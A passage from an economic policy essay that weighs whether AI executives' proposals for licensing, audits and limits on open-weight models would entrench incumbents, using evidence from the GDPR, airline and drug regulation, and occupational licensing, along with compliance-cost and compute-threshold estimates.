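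Carpenter and Moss call capture strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a complete replacement, and weak when the industry has reduced the benefits of a rule that is still worth having. In the example of the two firms, suppose either version of the safety rule would prevent harm worth 700. The equal rule costs 236, for a net benefit of 464. If the incumbent lobbies successfully for the unequal rule, which costs 534.5, the net benefit drops to 165.5. This is weak capture, because repealing the rule would still make matters worse. If the harm were worth only 400, the same lobbying would produce strong capture, because the unequal rule would cost more than the harm it prevented, while the equal rule would still be worth having. Whether capture is weak or strong here depends on the size of the danger, which is what the two sides dispute most.

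Moss and Carpenter write in the book's conclusion that the evidence no longer supports the extreme view that powerful incumbents always secure barriers to entry, though that view still appeals to many people. They think much of the apparent capture in recent decades has weakened regulation. Companies can unite more easily behind a call for fewer rules, which saves all of them money, than behind a barrier that helps some and hurts others.

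If the two firms get the equal rule repealed, each gains 59, so neither has a reason to object. Under the unequal rule, their interests conflict. If the equal rule would have prevented harm worth 700, the public loses 464 on balance when it is repealed, compared with 298.5 when the unequal rule replaces it. Ng's charge concerns only the loss from the unequal rule. Someone who looked only for that loss could miss a larger one, caused by AI companies acting together to defeat a useful rule.

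### A checklist for a book's proposal

Carpenter and Moss wrote their test for existing regulations, but with some adjustment it yields six questions to ask about a proposal in an executive's book.

1. What harm is the rule meant to prevent, and what evidence would show that the harm is too small to justify it?
2. Is there a cheaper rule that would prevent the same harm? If so, the difference in cost is the part that calls for an explanation.
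3. How would the cost fall on the author's firm, on existing rivals and on firms that have not entered yet? A fixed cost and a cost that grows with sales can have opposite effects.
4. Does the author accept changes that would keep the protection and remove his firm's advantage, such as free testing for small developers?
5. What has the firm done to obtain the rule, in meetings, draft laws and political spending, and did it ask for the same thing in private as in the book?
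6. Did those efforts change what the government did?

A book can help with the first four questions. The fifth requires records from outside the book, and the sixth can't be answered until a government acts. A proposal that nobody has adopted has not changed any policy, so a critic can use a book to establish at most an attempt at capture. The public interest is also harder to identify for a proposal than for an agency's rule. Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that one might look for it in the statutes Congress has passed, then ask whether an agency has departed from them. That test doesn't work for a proposed statute, because Congress has not yet passed it.

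The fourth question is probably the most useful for judging motives, because an author can answer it easily. If he wants protection from a danger, he should accept a cheaper way to get it. But his refusal would prove little on its own, since he might honestly believe the cheaper way would fail.

Samuel Crombie, a former Microsoft product manager, and Jack Nicastro, of the Foundation for Economic Education, made a charge of capture in Econlib that shows how the questions apply. They objected to Altman's request to the Senate for an agency to license large models. They argue that OpenAI seeks profit, that a licence would be a barrier to entry, and that Altman had met senators privately and dined with members of the House. These points partly answer the third and fifth questions. But Crombie and Nicastro describe the danger as science fiction without saying what would change their minds, and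 they don't compare the licence with another rule that would address it or identify a policy that shifted. They have shown that OpenAI had a motive and took some action, which falls well short of showing capture. They also write that the cost of computing already makes entry difficult. To the extent that this is true, a licence would keep out fewer firms than they suppose, and OpenAI would gain less from one.

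## What happened to competition when other industries were regulated

Theory can explain how a rule might shut out rivals, but estimating how many requires evidence from past regulation. In other industries, governments have tried most of the remedies that the executives' books propose, including audits, record-keeping, product approval and licences to enter a market. Economists have measured the effects of several of these, though seldom with a good comparison group, because a national law usually applies to every firm at once.

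### Web suppliers after the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, lets companies handle personal data without a licence. But they must have a legal basis such as the user's consent, audit their own practices and report breaches. Fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. The law is therefore a fair test of the books' milder proposals, such as compulsory audits and records.

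Most websites rely on outside vendors to place advertisements, count visitors or host videos. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites through 2018. When a browser opens a page, it also contacts the vendors' servers, so software can record which vendors each site uses. The researchers browsed through a connection that made them appear to be in France. Within a week of the GDPR deadline, websites were using 15 percent fewer vendors on average, and three quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline.

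Websites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, so ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The index rose 17 percent for all vendors, from 146 to 171, and 25 percent for advertising vendors, from 348 to 436. When a site that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's dropped one, it kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Without Google and Facebook in the calculation, concentration fell slightly.

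Google and Facebook gained a larger share of a smaller market. Google Analytics, which counts visitors, fell from 78 to 72 percent of the sampled sites. Johnson and colleagues had no price data, so they could not tell whether either company earned more as a result. However, they cite a Wall Street Journal analysis which found that both companies' revenue grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market that year.

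Concentration rose by 20 percent among websites that used a known privacy tool, such as a consent notice, and by 17 percent among the rest. The increase does not seem to have come from people consenting more readily to names they knew, which is why economists had expected privacy law to favour large firms. The websites chose the big vendors, perhaps because those vendors offered a better product or seemed legally safer. A hospital or bank that was responsible for the AI it used might well choose a large supplier for the same reasons, even if the law treated all suppliers alike.

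By the end of 2018 the index for all vendors had returned to its starting level, while advertising was still 6 percent more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the law, and regulators fined nobody in this industry until December 2020. The effect may have faded because the market adjusted, or because websites noticed that nobody was enforcing the rules. There was no unaffected group of websites to compare with, and Johnson and colleagues put more trust in the first week's figures than in the later ones.

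### Apps and new firms after the GDPR

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives a larger and more disputed estimate for mobile apps. It followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been leaving the store each quarter, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year, about 1.1 million more apps left than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47 percent.

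A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was getting better at detecting copies and other poor-quality apps. Almost 117,000 apps disappeared in one day at the end of March 2018, before the GDPR applied. Apple had always cleared out old apps, and the number in its store hardly changed between the first and second quarters of that year.

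The Oxford criticism seriously weakens the estimate of exits. It weakens the estimate of entry less, because Janßen and colleagues found that new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. Entry also stayed low, with about 60,000 new apps a quarter reaching the Play Store in 2020, compared with roughly 200,000 before the law.

The lost entry probably mattered more for competition than the exits did. The apps that left around the deadline together had only about 3 percent of the market. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, nearly as much as the number of all new apps, which suggests that developers could not tell in advance which apps would succeed. A rule that discourages the least promising entrants may therefore also discourage some that would have become serious competitors.

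Janßen and colleagues also lacked a clean comparison group. In the year after the law, 42 percent of apps from EU developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of those from six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Either the law affected apps far beyond Europe or something else was removing them. Their survey of 650 German developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

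Studies with a comparison group also found less new business. Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States and estimated that the GDPR reduced the number of European technology deals by 26 percent. If some investors moved their money from Europe to America, the comparison exaggerates the loss. In Britain, Pantelis Koutroumpis and colleagues found 12 percent less entry in the sectors the data regulator watched most closely than in others.

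A privacy law can hurt incumbents too. *How Data Privacy Regulations Affect Competition* argues that such rules raise a barrier to newcomers but also erode the advantage an established firm gets from the data it has collected. For *Unlocking growth*, Decarolis and Firullo (2025) interviewed experts who said that small firms often ignore the GDPR and that regulators seldom check them, which leaves large firms to bear the full cost. Amazon paid for that review and has an obvious interest in the complaint, but the complaint is plausible.

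General duties may be expensive because firms have to work out what they require. In the same interviews, the experts said that working out what the law required accounted for most of the lasting cost, more than buying new technology. A legal opinion costs a small firm about as much as a large one, so vague wording adds a fixed cost. Suleyman's phrase "responsible certified developers" would need a lot of interpretation.

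### Forty years without a new national airline

American aviation offers the clearest case of a licence that closed a market. In 1938 Congress set up what became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) to decide which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. The airlines wanted this regulation, and according to the Cato Institute, one executive told Congress that year that they needed protection from "destructive competition".

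Borenstein and Rose (2014) report in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* that existing airlines automatically received the right to keep flying their routes. After that, the Civil Aeronautics Board never let a new company become a trunk airline (a large national carrier), although passenger traffic grew by about 14 to 16 percent a year until 1977. Mergers reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to 11. Even an existing airline that wanted to fly another's route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there. By 1958, one airline had at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 busiest routes, and two airlines together had that much on another 57.

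The board gave little weight to efficiency when it awarded routes. Kaplan and Graham, who were economists at the board, wrote in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that it often did not try to find out which airline could serve a route most cheaply. It also gave profitable routes to struggling airlines to keep them in business.

Federal control did not extend to flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares on those flights with federally regulated ones. In 1965 Michael Levine found that the lowest fare between Boston and Washington was $24.65. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged $11.43 from Los Angeles to San Francisco on the same type of aircraft, for a route only 59 miles shorter. Theodore Keeler later estimated that federally regulated fares in 1968 were between 20 and almost 100 percent above the long-run cost of a competitive airline.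 California's routes were unusually busy, which may have helped keep fares down, so Levine and others compared them with busy eastern routes.

The protected airlines did not make unusually high profits. They could not compete on price, so they added flights, which left more of their seats empty. By the early 1970s the average flight was less than half full, while flights within California had been more than 71 percent full in the early 1960s. Some of the money also went to pilots and other staff in higher wages. A barrier to entry can therefore cost customers a great deal without making the incumbents rich, so a rule may be protecting an incumbent even if its profits are modest.

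Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares in a 1978 law, after airlines were no longer united in opposing the change. New airlines quickly appeared. The effect on prices is harder to measure. After inflation, the average fare per mile fell by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after the law, but it had fallen by 2.1 percent a year in the decade before, so a simple comparison shows no benefit.

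Borenstein and Rose therefore compared actual fares with those set by the board's formula, which the government still updates for changes in costs. Actual fares in 2011 were about 26 percent lower, saving passengers roughly $31 billion that year by their estimate. The estimate excludes any efficiency gains that deregulation may have produced, which would make the benefit larger. But the formula assumes that flights are 55 percent full, while those in 2011 were 83 percent full, so part of the saving came from more crowded, less comfortable flights.

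On balance, Borenstein and Rose find little reason to regret airline deregulation, though they list the market power of dominant airlines among the remaining worries. After a series of mergers, four airlines carried most of America's domestic passengers by the mid-2010s. Ending the licence requirement let new airlines in, but it did not guarantee that the industry would keep many competitors.

### Aircraft safety

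Suleyman was referring to safety regulation, a different system, when he said that strict licensing had made aircraft "unbelievably safe". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs and checks that airlines operate safely, but it does not consider whether the market needs another airline. The 1978 law did not change the FAA's powers, and Borenstein and Rose report little sign that economic and safety regulation affected each other much. Many new airlines entered the market even though they still had to satisfy the safety inspectors.

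The airline evidence is the best in Suleyman's favour, since it shows that a strict safety regime can exist in a market that many new companies enter. But a developer of frontier models has more in common with an aircraft manufacturer than with an airline. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all the world's large passenger jets. Certification adds to the cost of challenging them, but so do factories, engineers and decades of experience, and nobody has a good estimate of how much certification contributes.

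*Certified Safe* (2024) describes how a system like aircraft certification might work for AI. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computation would need a regulator's permission before training a model. During training, the developer and regulator would agree on safety requirements and an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only after it passed these tests. According to the paper, only two people died in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024. A collision over Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, but the long-run record is still very good.

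The comparison with aviation does not hold for testing. An aviation inspector can draw on decades of accident reports and well-understood physics. *Certified Safe* lists among its main challenges how to write a complete set of requirements for AI and how to design reliable experiments for them. Until those problems are solved, an AI regulator would have to rely more on its own judgement or the companies'.

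Aviation has also shown the danger of relying on companies to inspect themselves. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking on the 737 MAX, and regulators did not fully understand a flight-control system that could push the aircraft's nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The failure made flying less safe and did not involve shutting out competitors. An incumbent with influence over its own inspection may use it to make the inspection easier.

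### Drug approval

The American system for approving medicines is closer to what *Certified Safe* proposes, because a company must prove its product safe before selling it. Congress first required this in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. At first the FDA had only 60 days to object. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress gave the agency more time and required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe.

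After the 1962 law, the number of genuinely new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law caused essentially all of the fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas then compared the United States with Britain. They found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also fell about threefold in Britain, so something besides American law was evidently making drugs harder to find. Britain was not a perfect comparison, because it had also tightened its rules after thalidomide, though less severely.

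In a 1990 article, Thomas found that drug regulation had devastated the research productivity of small firms but had done little harm to that of the largest. The largest firms also gained sales because fewer small firms were bringing out competing drugs. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to fitting the theory of raising rivals' costs. But drug companies had fought much of the 1962 law, so the largest firms probably hadn't planned the advantage.

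The 1962 law also had benefits, though they are harder to count. It applied to drugs already on sale, and the FDA reviewed 3,443 products it had approved since 1938. It found 1,051 of them, almost a third, ineffective for their claimed uses. Patients had been paying for those drugs and perhaps going without better ones. Some had been on sale for more than 20 years, even though Peltzman thought the market would soon have exposed most bad drugs without the law.

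The FDA can also cause harm by being slow. Tomas Philipson and colleagues studied a 1992 law under which companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. They estimated that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. The study did not test whether drugs should need approval at all, but it shows that the same standard can do much more good when the regulator has enough staff to apply it promptly.

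Drug approval requirements have not permanently kept small companies out of the industry. Many new medicines now come from small biotechnology firms, which raise money from investors and often sell a promising drug to a larger company before the most expensive trials. The FDA also waives its application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first drug, but the fee is small compared with the cost of testing a drug.

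### Occupational licences

Suleyman's proposal to certify developers partly resembles occupational licensing. The economists Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found in a national survey that 29 percent of American workers needed a government licence for their job, and that these workers earned about 18 percent more than similar people without one. Part of the gap may reflect differences in ability that the survey did not measure.

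Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, where one state licensed an occupation and the other did not. Licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17 to 27 percent. This design is better than a national survey because neighbouring counties have much the same economy.

Stricter rules have often raised prices without improving quality. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of new Air Force recruits, who had grown up in different states. Recruits from states with stricter tests for dentists did not have better teeth, although dentists in those states charged more. Kleiner and other colleagues later studied state limits on what nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training, could do without a doctor. Stricter limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent and had no measurable effect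 on infant deaths.

Midwives are an exception. Mark Anderson and colleagues studied laws that American states and cities passed between 1900 and 1940, and found that licensing midwives reduced deaths among mothers by about 7 percent. Those laws set a minimum standard where none had existed, while the dental study compared strict licensing with a somewhat looser form. A basic standard may do a lot of good in a dangerous and largely untrained occupation, even if making it stricter later does very little.

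Members of an occupation often help run its licensing board. In North Carolina, six of the eight members of the dental board were practising dentists. In the 2000s, the board ordered non-dentists, who charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a board controlled by active members of a profession could not claim a state's immunity from antitrust law unless the state actively supervised it.

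### Rules that large firms backed or fought

Large firms have sometimes supported a rule without gaining the advantage their critics expected. In 2009 Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, supported the law, while its main rivals opposed it. Opponents called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" and argued that limits on advertising and new products would lock in the company's lead. Philip Morris had about half of the American cigarette market both in 2009 and ten years later.

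A steady share might be a sign that the law had protected the leader. But the law did not initially cover e-cigarettes. The FDA extended its rules to them in 2016, but it let existing products stay on sale and postponed the deadline for approval applications. Over the next few years a newcomer, Juul, took most of the e-cigarette market. Applications fell due in 2020, and in 2021 the FDA rejected applications for more than a million flavoured products, many from small companies. A barrier to entry may have little value to an incumbent while customers can switch to a product that avoids it, and may become valuable once the regulator enforces it against that product too.

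The Dodd-Frank Act, which Andreessen used as proof that big firms win from regulation, included a provision that restricted only large banks. It limited the fee that a bank with more than $10 billion in assets could collect from a shop when a customer paid by debit card. The banks lobbied hard to delay the limit, but in June 2011 they fell six votes short in the Senate. The average fee at the large banks then dropped from about 50 cents to 24, while smaller banks' fees hardly changed.

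The banks recovered some of the money through other charges, and some of the retailers that had lobbied for the limit were very large. Even so, the case shows that a legislature can write a rule that applies only to incumbents and defend it against their opposition. Ng's proposal for duties that grow with a product's number of users works on the same principle.

### What this suggests for AI

The cases differ in how much a rule costs new entrants, how freely officials can refuse them entry, and how much influence incumbents have over the standard.

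| Rule | Cost to an entrant | Grounds for refusal | Incumbents' role | Effect on competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline route licences | Long proceedings | Harm to existing airlines | Sought the system and kept their routes | No new trunk airline for 40 years |
| Airline safety checks | Training, maintenance, records | Safety | No veto over newcomers | Many entrants after 1978 |
| Drug approval | Very high, mostly trials | Safety and effectiveness | Opposed much of the 1962 law | Research by small firms fell most |
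| Occupational licences | Training and examinations | Failure to qualify | Often run the boards | Fewer workers, higher prices |
| GDPR | Mostly fixed compliance costs | No permit needed | No control over entry | Brief rise in web concentration, longer fall in new apps |
| Debit card fee limit | None for small banks | No permit needed | Large banks opposed it | Revenue fell only at large banks |

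Competition fell most where regulators had discretion over which firms could enter. The CAB could reject a safe, well-financed airline because it might take passengers from another. Rules that imposed high fixed costs reduced the number of small firms, but those that found investors could still compete. Where incumbents controlled the standard, as in dentistry, prices rose, often without an improvement in quality. These cases cannot show how much each feature contributed, because there are only a few of them and some rules combined several features.

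AI differs from most of these industries because building a leading model is very expensive even without regulation. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm could supply it more cheaply than several. Training costs a great deal, but serving one more customer costs very little, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. Chips, data and skilled staff are also scarce. New airlines entered quickly once the CAB was removed because it had been their main obstacle, but new AI developers would still face the cost of training if frontier AI needed no licence.

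For the same reason, a licence might add little to the barrier to entry at the frontier. *Certified Safe* put the cost of training a leading model at more than $100 million in 2024 and projected that it would reach $1 billion by 2027. If certification cost $10 million, it would add 10 percent to the 2024 cost and 1 percent to the 2027 cost. But a company that spent $1 million adapting an existing model would pay ten times that amount for certification. Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition among models behind the frontier, and the experience with drugs and apps suggests that a fixed cost would damage competition most there.

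Vipra and Korinek also see a possible safety benefit in concentration, because developers in a close race may release products sooner and spend less on safety research. The studies of airlines, apps and dentists involved no such danger to weigh against lost competition.

The board's treatment of existing airlines is more worrying because AI, like commercial aviation in 1938, is a young industry. The board gave permanent rights to the companies already flying, and almost all the growth of the next 40 years went to them. An AI law that imposed tests on later developers but exempted existing ones would give the existing developers a similar advantage, even if the tests were sensible.

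## Which firms the books' proposals would favour

Suleyman never defined the "most sophisticated" systems that would need a licence, but legislators have since had to define similar categories. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all put extra duties on the developers of the most powerful models. These laws mostly oblige developers to assess risks, report serious incidents and disclose their safety practices, and none requires a licence. But a legislature that wanted licences could easily borrow the laws' thresholds, so they give a rough idea of how many companies would have to apply.

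### How many developers the enacted thresholds cover

All three laws start with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU's is 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level. The count probably dates from 2025, so the number is likely higher now. The 33 models come from a smaller number of developers, because several have released more than one.

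California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) explains that the total includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the number of such companies at about five to eight, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. That figure is only a rough guide, because the Brookings piece states that no model had yet reached 10<sup>26</sup>, while Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, passed that level in February 2025.

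New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had spent at least $100 million on computing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The law should therefore cover roughly the same companies as California's when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

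A start-up that raises $1 billion, spends most of it on training and has few customers would have been a large developer under New York's original test, but it is not one under the revenue test. Inflection was such a company in 2023.

A revenue test also keeps the number of regulated companies from growing as fast as the number of powerful models. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with the 2030 figure ranging from about 60 in its conservative scenario to more than 500 in its aggressive one. A licensing office that relied on the compute threshold alone might start with a handful of applications and face hundreds within a few years.

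*Certified Safe* reported that training a model with the ability implied by the 10<sup>26</sup> computation threshold cost over $150 million in 2024, and projected that better chips and training methods would cut this to $1 million by 2028. By then, a licence based on ability rather than computation would apply to quite small start-ups.

### Compliance costs for large and small developers

Published cost estimates are poor, and the most detailed ones concern other California rules. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?*, a study from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, examined a state regulation requiring companies to assess the risks of how they use personal data. Officials had estimated 120 hours of work in the first year. The study also used language models as simulated compliance officers, and Claude and Grok produced estimates of 400 to 580 hours.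 The study gives the officials' average wage as $56.40 an hour, which makes the official cost about $6,800 and the models' highest estimate about $33,000.

AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* also used language models, and estimated that complying with a broad bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years, or up to $600,000 a year. AEI itself calls such estimates notoriously unreliable, and neither rule is about frontier models. The table also includes an assumed $10 million cost for certifying a frontier model, to show the possible effect of a much more demanding rule.

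| Yearly cost | Share of OpenAI's 2025 revenue (about $13 billion) | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of a start-up's $1 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33,000 | 0.0003% | 0.007% | 3.3% |
| $600,000 | 0.005% | 0.12% | 60% |
| $10 million | 0.08% | 2% | 1,000% |

The burden on the start-up is severe in two of the three cases, but the $500 million revenue test would exempt it from most duties under the California and New York laws. As enacted, these laws impose little paperwork that would keep small companies out. They would be a much greater barrier if a legislature removed the revenue test and added certification.

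A fixed certification cost would also weigh more heavily on developers of models that are cheaper to train. OpenAI spent roughly $100 million training GPT-4, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million on its V3 model, excluding earlier research. A $10 million certification would have added about 10 percent to the cost of GPT-4 but roughly tripled the cost of V3.

Penalties can favour large companies too. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 13 minutes of that spending. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have set penalties as a percentage of computing costs, according to the law firm ZwillGen.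 Those penalties would have grown with a developer's computing costs and deterred the largest developers more.

### Gains and losses by proposal

The table shows the likely effects of each proposal if it alone became law in the United States. It compares firms with their competitors, so a firm can be listed as gaining even if the rule costs it money.

| Proposal | Likely gainers | Likely losers |
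|---|---|---|
| Licence to train | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta; Chinese developers outside the law's reach | New frontier developers; Mistral, if the rule covers foreign firms and the threshold is low |
| Licence to release | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Meta, Mistral and Chinese open-weight developers |
| Mandatory audits | Companies that already pay for extensive testing | Smaller developers, unless someone else pays |
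| Limits on open weights | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Open-weight developers and the start-ups that build on their models |
| Control of chips and cloud | Google and other established cloud providers | Nvidia, new cloud providers, Chinese developers |
| Required safety spending | Companies that already do much safety research, such as Anthropic | Developers that rely on other people's research |
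| Taxes on capital | Businesses that employ many people and few machines | Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia |

A licence to train helps established developers only if they can get it quickly. *Certified Safe* notes that firms with many products tend to get approval faster and with less evidence, as happens with drugs. Yet delay can hurt the leader most. If free models match a new closed model after six months, a three-month wait for permission to release it halves the time its developer can charge a premium. This assumes the free models do not have to wait, as when they come from abroad or fall below the threshold. If every developer had to wait equally long, the leader would keep its advantage.

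Microsoft has mixed interests in a licence to release models. It builds its own models and has a large investment in OpenAI, but its cloud business also earns money by hosting other developers' models, including open ones. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) notes that Mistral, the French developer, publishes some models but keeps its most advanced ones proprietary. A rule that covered only the most powerful open models might therefore have little effect on it.

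Controls on computing would give some companies awkward power over others. Microsoft and Google both train models and rent computing to other developers. Vipra and Korinek reported in 2023 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and Google was Anthropic's preferred one. If governments made cloud companies check customers and report large training runs, Google could learn a lot about a rival's plans. Such a law is realistic, since SB 1047 would have put duties on computing providers and even auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

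Nvidia would lose sales to any customer the government barred from buying its chips, and it is no longer the only major supplier. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equal in computing power to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s, double the previous quarter's total. Some buyers also get around chip controls. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia. Controls that can be evaded give an advantage to developers willing to break the law, which is bad for both competition and safety.

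Suleyman's safety quota would affect firms more evenly, though large companies would still get more for their money. If the quota were a fifth of research spending, a start-up with a $5 million research budget could hire perhaps three or four people, while a company with a $5 billion budget could afford a full research team. The larger company could also more easily relabel ordinary product testing as safety research. Letting small developers pool their quotas would help them fund larger teams, but it would not reduce the large company's advantage in relabelling.

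*The Coming Wave* proposes a tax on capital, which would fall most heavily on the owners of data centres. Start-ups that rent computing would pay part of it through higher prices, and those that sell automation might lose customers if it cost more to replace workers with machines. Even so, the largest technology companies have more reason to dislike this tax than any of the book's other proposals, since they own the most equipment.

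### How far open-weight models are behind

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones depend on what one measures. In an October 2026 comparison on cybersecurity, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In a September column for Townhall, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson put the gap for Meta's models at about four months. He named no source and disclosed that Claude had written nearly all of the column. Four to seven months is a fair summary, though the gap may be wider for some abilities.

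This gap is much shorter than Suleyman expected in 2023, when he said open models would remain two to three years behind for at least five years. By his own reasoning, restricting them is more urgent, because dangerous abilities spread sooner than he assumed. But users would also lose more from a restriction, because open models are now good enough to replace closed ones for many uses.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, explain how this limits prices. Once DeepSeek had released a model better than GPT-4, no company could charge much for anything GPT-4 could do. A closed developer can charge a premium only for tasks that no free model can yet handle. That premium lasts about six months, and a ban on powerful open models would extend it until another closed developer caught up.

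Cheaper AI models can easily save a start-up more than paperwork costs it. Goldstein and Salib report that OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) for its o3 model in January 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 in August. A start-up that sent 100 billion tokens a year would have paid $1 million at the first price and $125,000 at the second. The $875,000 saving exceeds AEI's highest yearly compliance figure. Competition from Google and Anthropic and better technology also contributed to the price cut, so a ban on open models would not have prevented all of it.

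A government can also ease the burden of paperwork on a small developer by paying for its audit, shortening the forms or exempting it altogether. It has no similar remedy for a ban, because it cannot give open-weight developers back control over copies that others have already downloaded.

Who would benefit from a ban depends on how far the government enforced it. If the United States stopped Meta from publishing powerful models but let Americans download Chinese ones, Z.ai and DeepSeek would gain the users that Meta lost. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain much more if American businesses also had to stop using the Chinese models. Hadfield describes one way to enforce such a rule, which is to penalise commercial buyers for using a model that its developer has not registered with the government. This would be easier to enforce against companies than against individuals, who could keep running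 downloaded copies at home.

The safety argument for a ban is strongest in areas like cybersecurity. A closed developer can watch for customers looking for weaknesses in other people's software and cut them off. After six or seven months, anyone can do the same work unsupervised on an open model. Defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses that closed models find, but many organisations are slow to install fixes. However, Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable rise in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the release of the powerful closed model Claude Fable 5. But a survey of individuals would probably miss a rare attack on a bank or a power company, so the result is only mildly reassuring.

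### Whether training costs already keep competitors out

Defenders of licensing can reply that training costs already keep most companies away from the frontier, so a licence would change few decisions about whether to enter. This reply is strongest if frontier AI is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can supply the market at a lower total cost than two firms splitting the same output.

Vipra and Korinek, who think frontier AI tends this way, describe obstacles to entrants besides the cost of computing and the scarcity of data and staff. A general-purpose model can serve many industries, so its developer can spread the cost more widely than a specialist could. Developers have also become more secretive about their methods. Vipra and Korinek thought computing costs in 2023 were too low to deter entrants for long, but they expected much larger models to be a more serious barrier.

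Goldstein and Salib disagree that AI is a natural monopoly. Both have ties to the Center for AI Safety, so hostility to safety rules is unlikely to explain their view. They point out that OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google, even though Google had far more money and had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. They doubt that a large user base gives a lasting advantage, because developers now improve models mainly by training them on problems with checkable answers. Customers also have different tastes, and some will pay for both ChatGPT and Claude.

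Goldstein and Salib argue that the market is large enough for several competitors to pay for training. They suppose that a model costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users. OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, which would leave $7 billion for competitors to spend on training. But on the same figures, one firm could serve everybody for $6 billion, while two firms that each trained a model would spend $7 billion between them. Strictly speaking, that fits the definition of a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib do show that the duplicated cost may be small enough for several firms to survive, which matters more for competition than whether the market meets that definition.

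They probably understate how often a leading developer has to spend the money. If a lead lasts only six months, the developer must keep paying for new models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. That total includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, but few newcomers could match even a small part of it.

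Two entrants from 2023, neither helped nor hindered by a licensing law, show how much money matters at the frontier. xAI started that year and by early 2025 had trained what was probably the first model to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Inflection raised $1.3 billion, but Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of his staff within a year.

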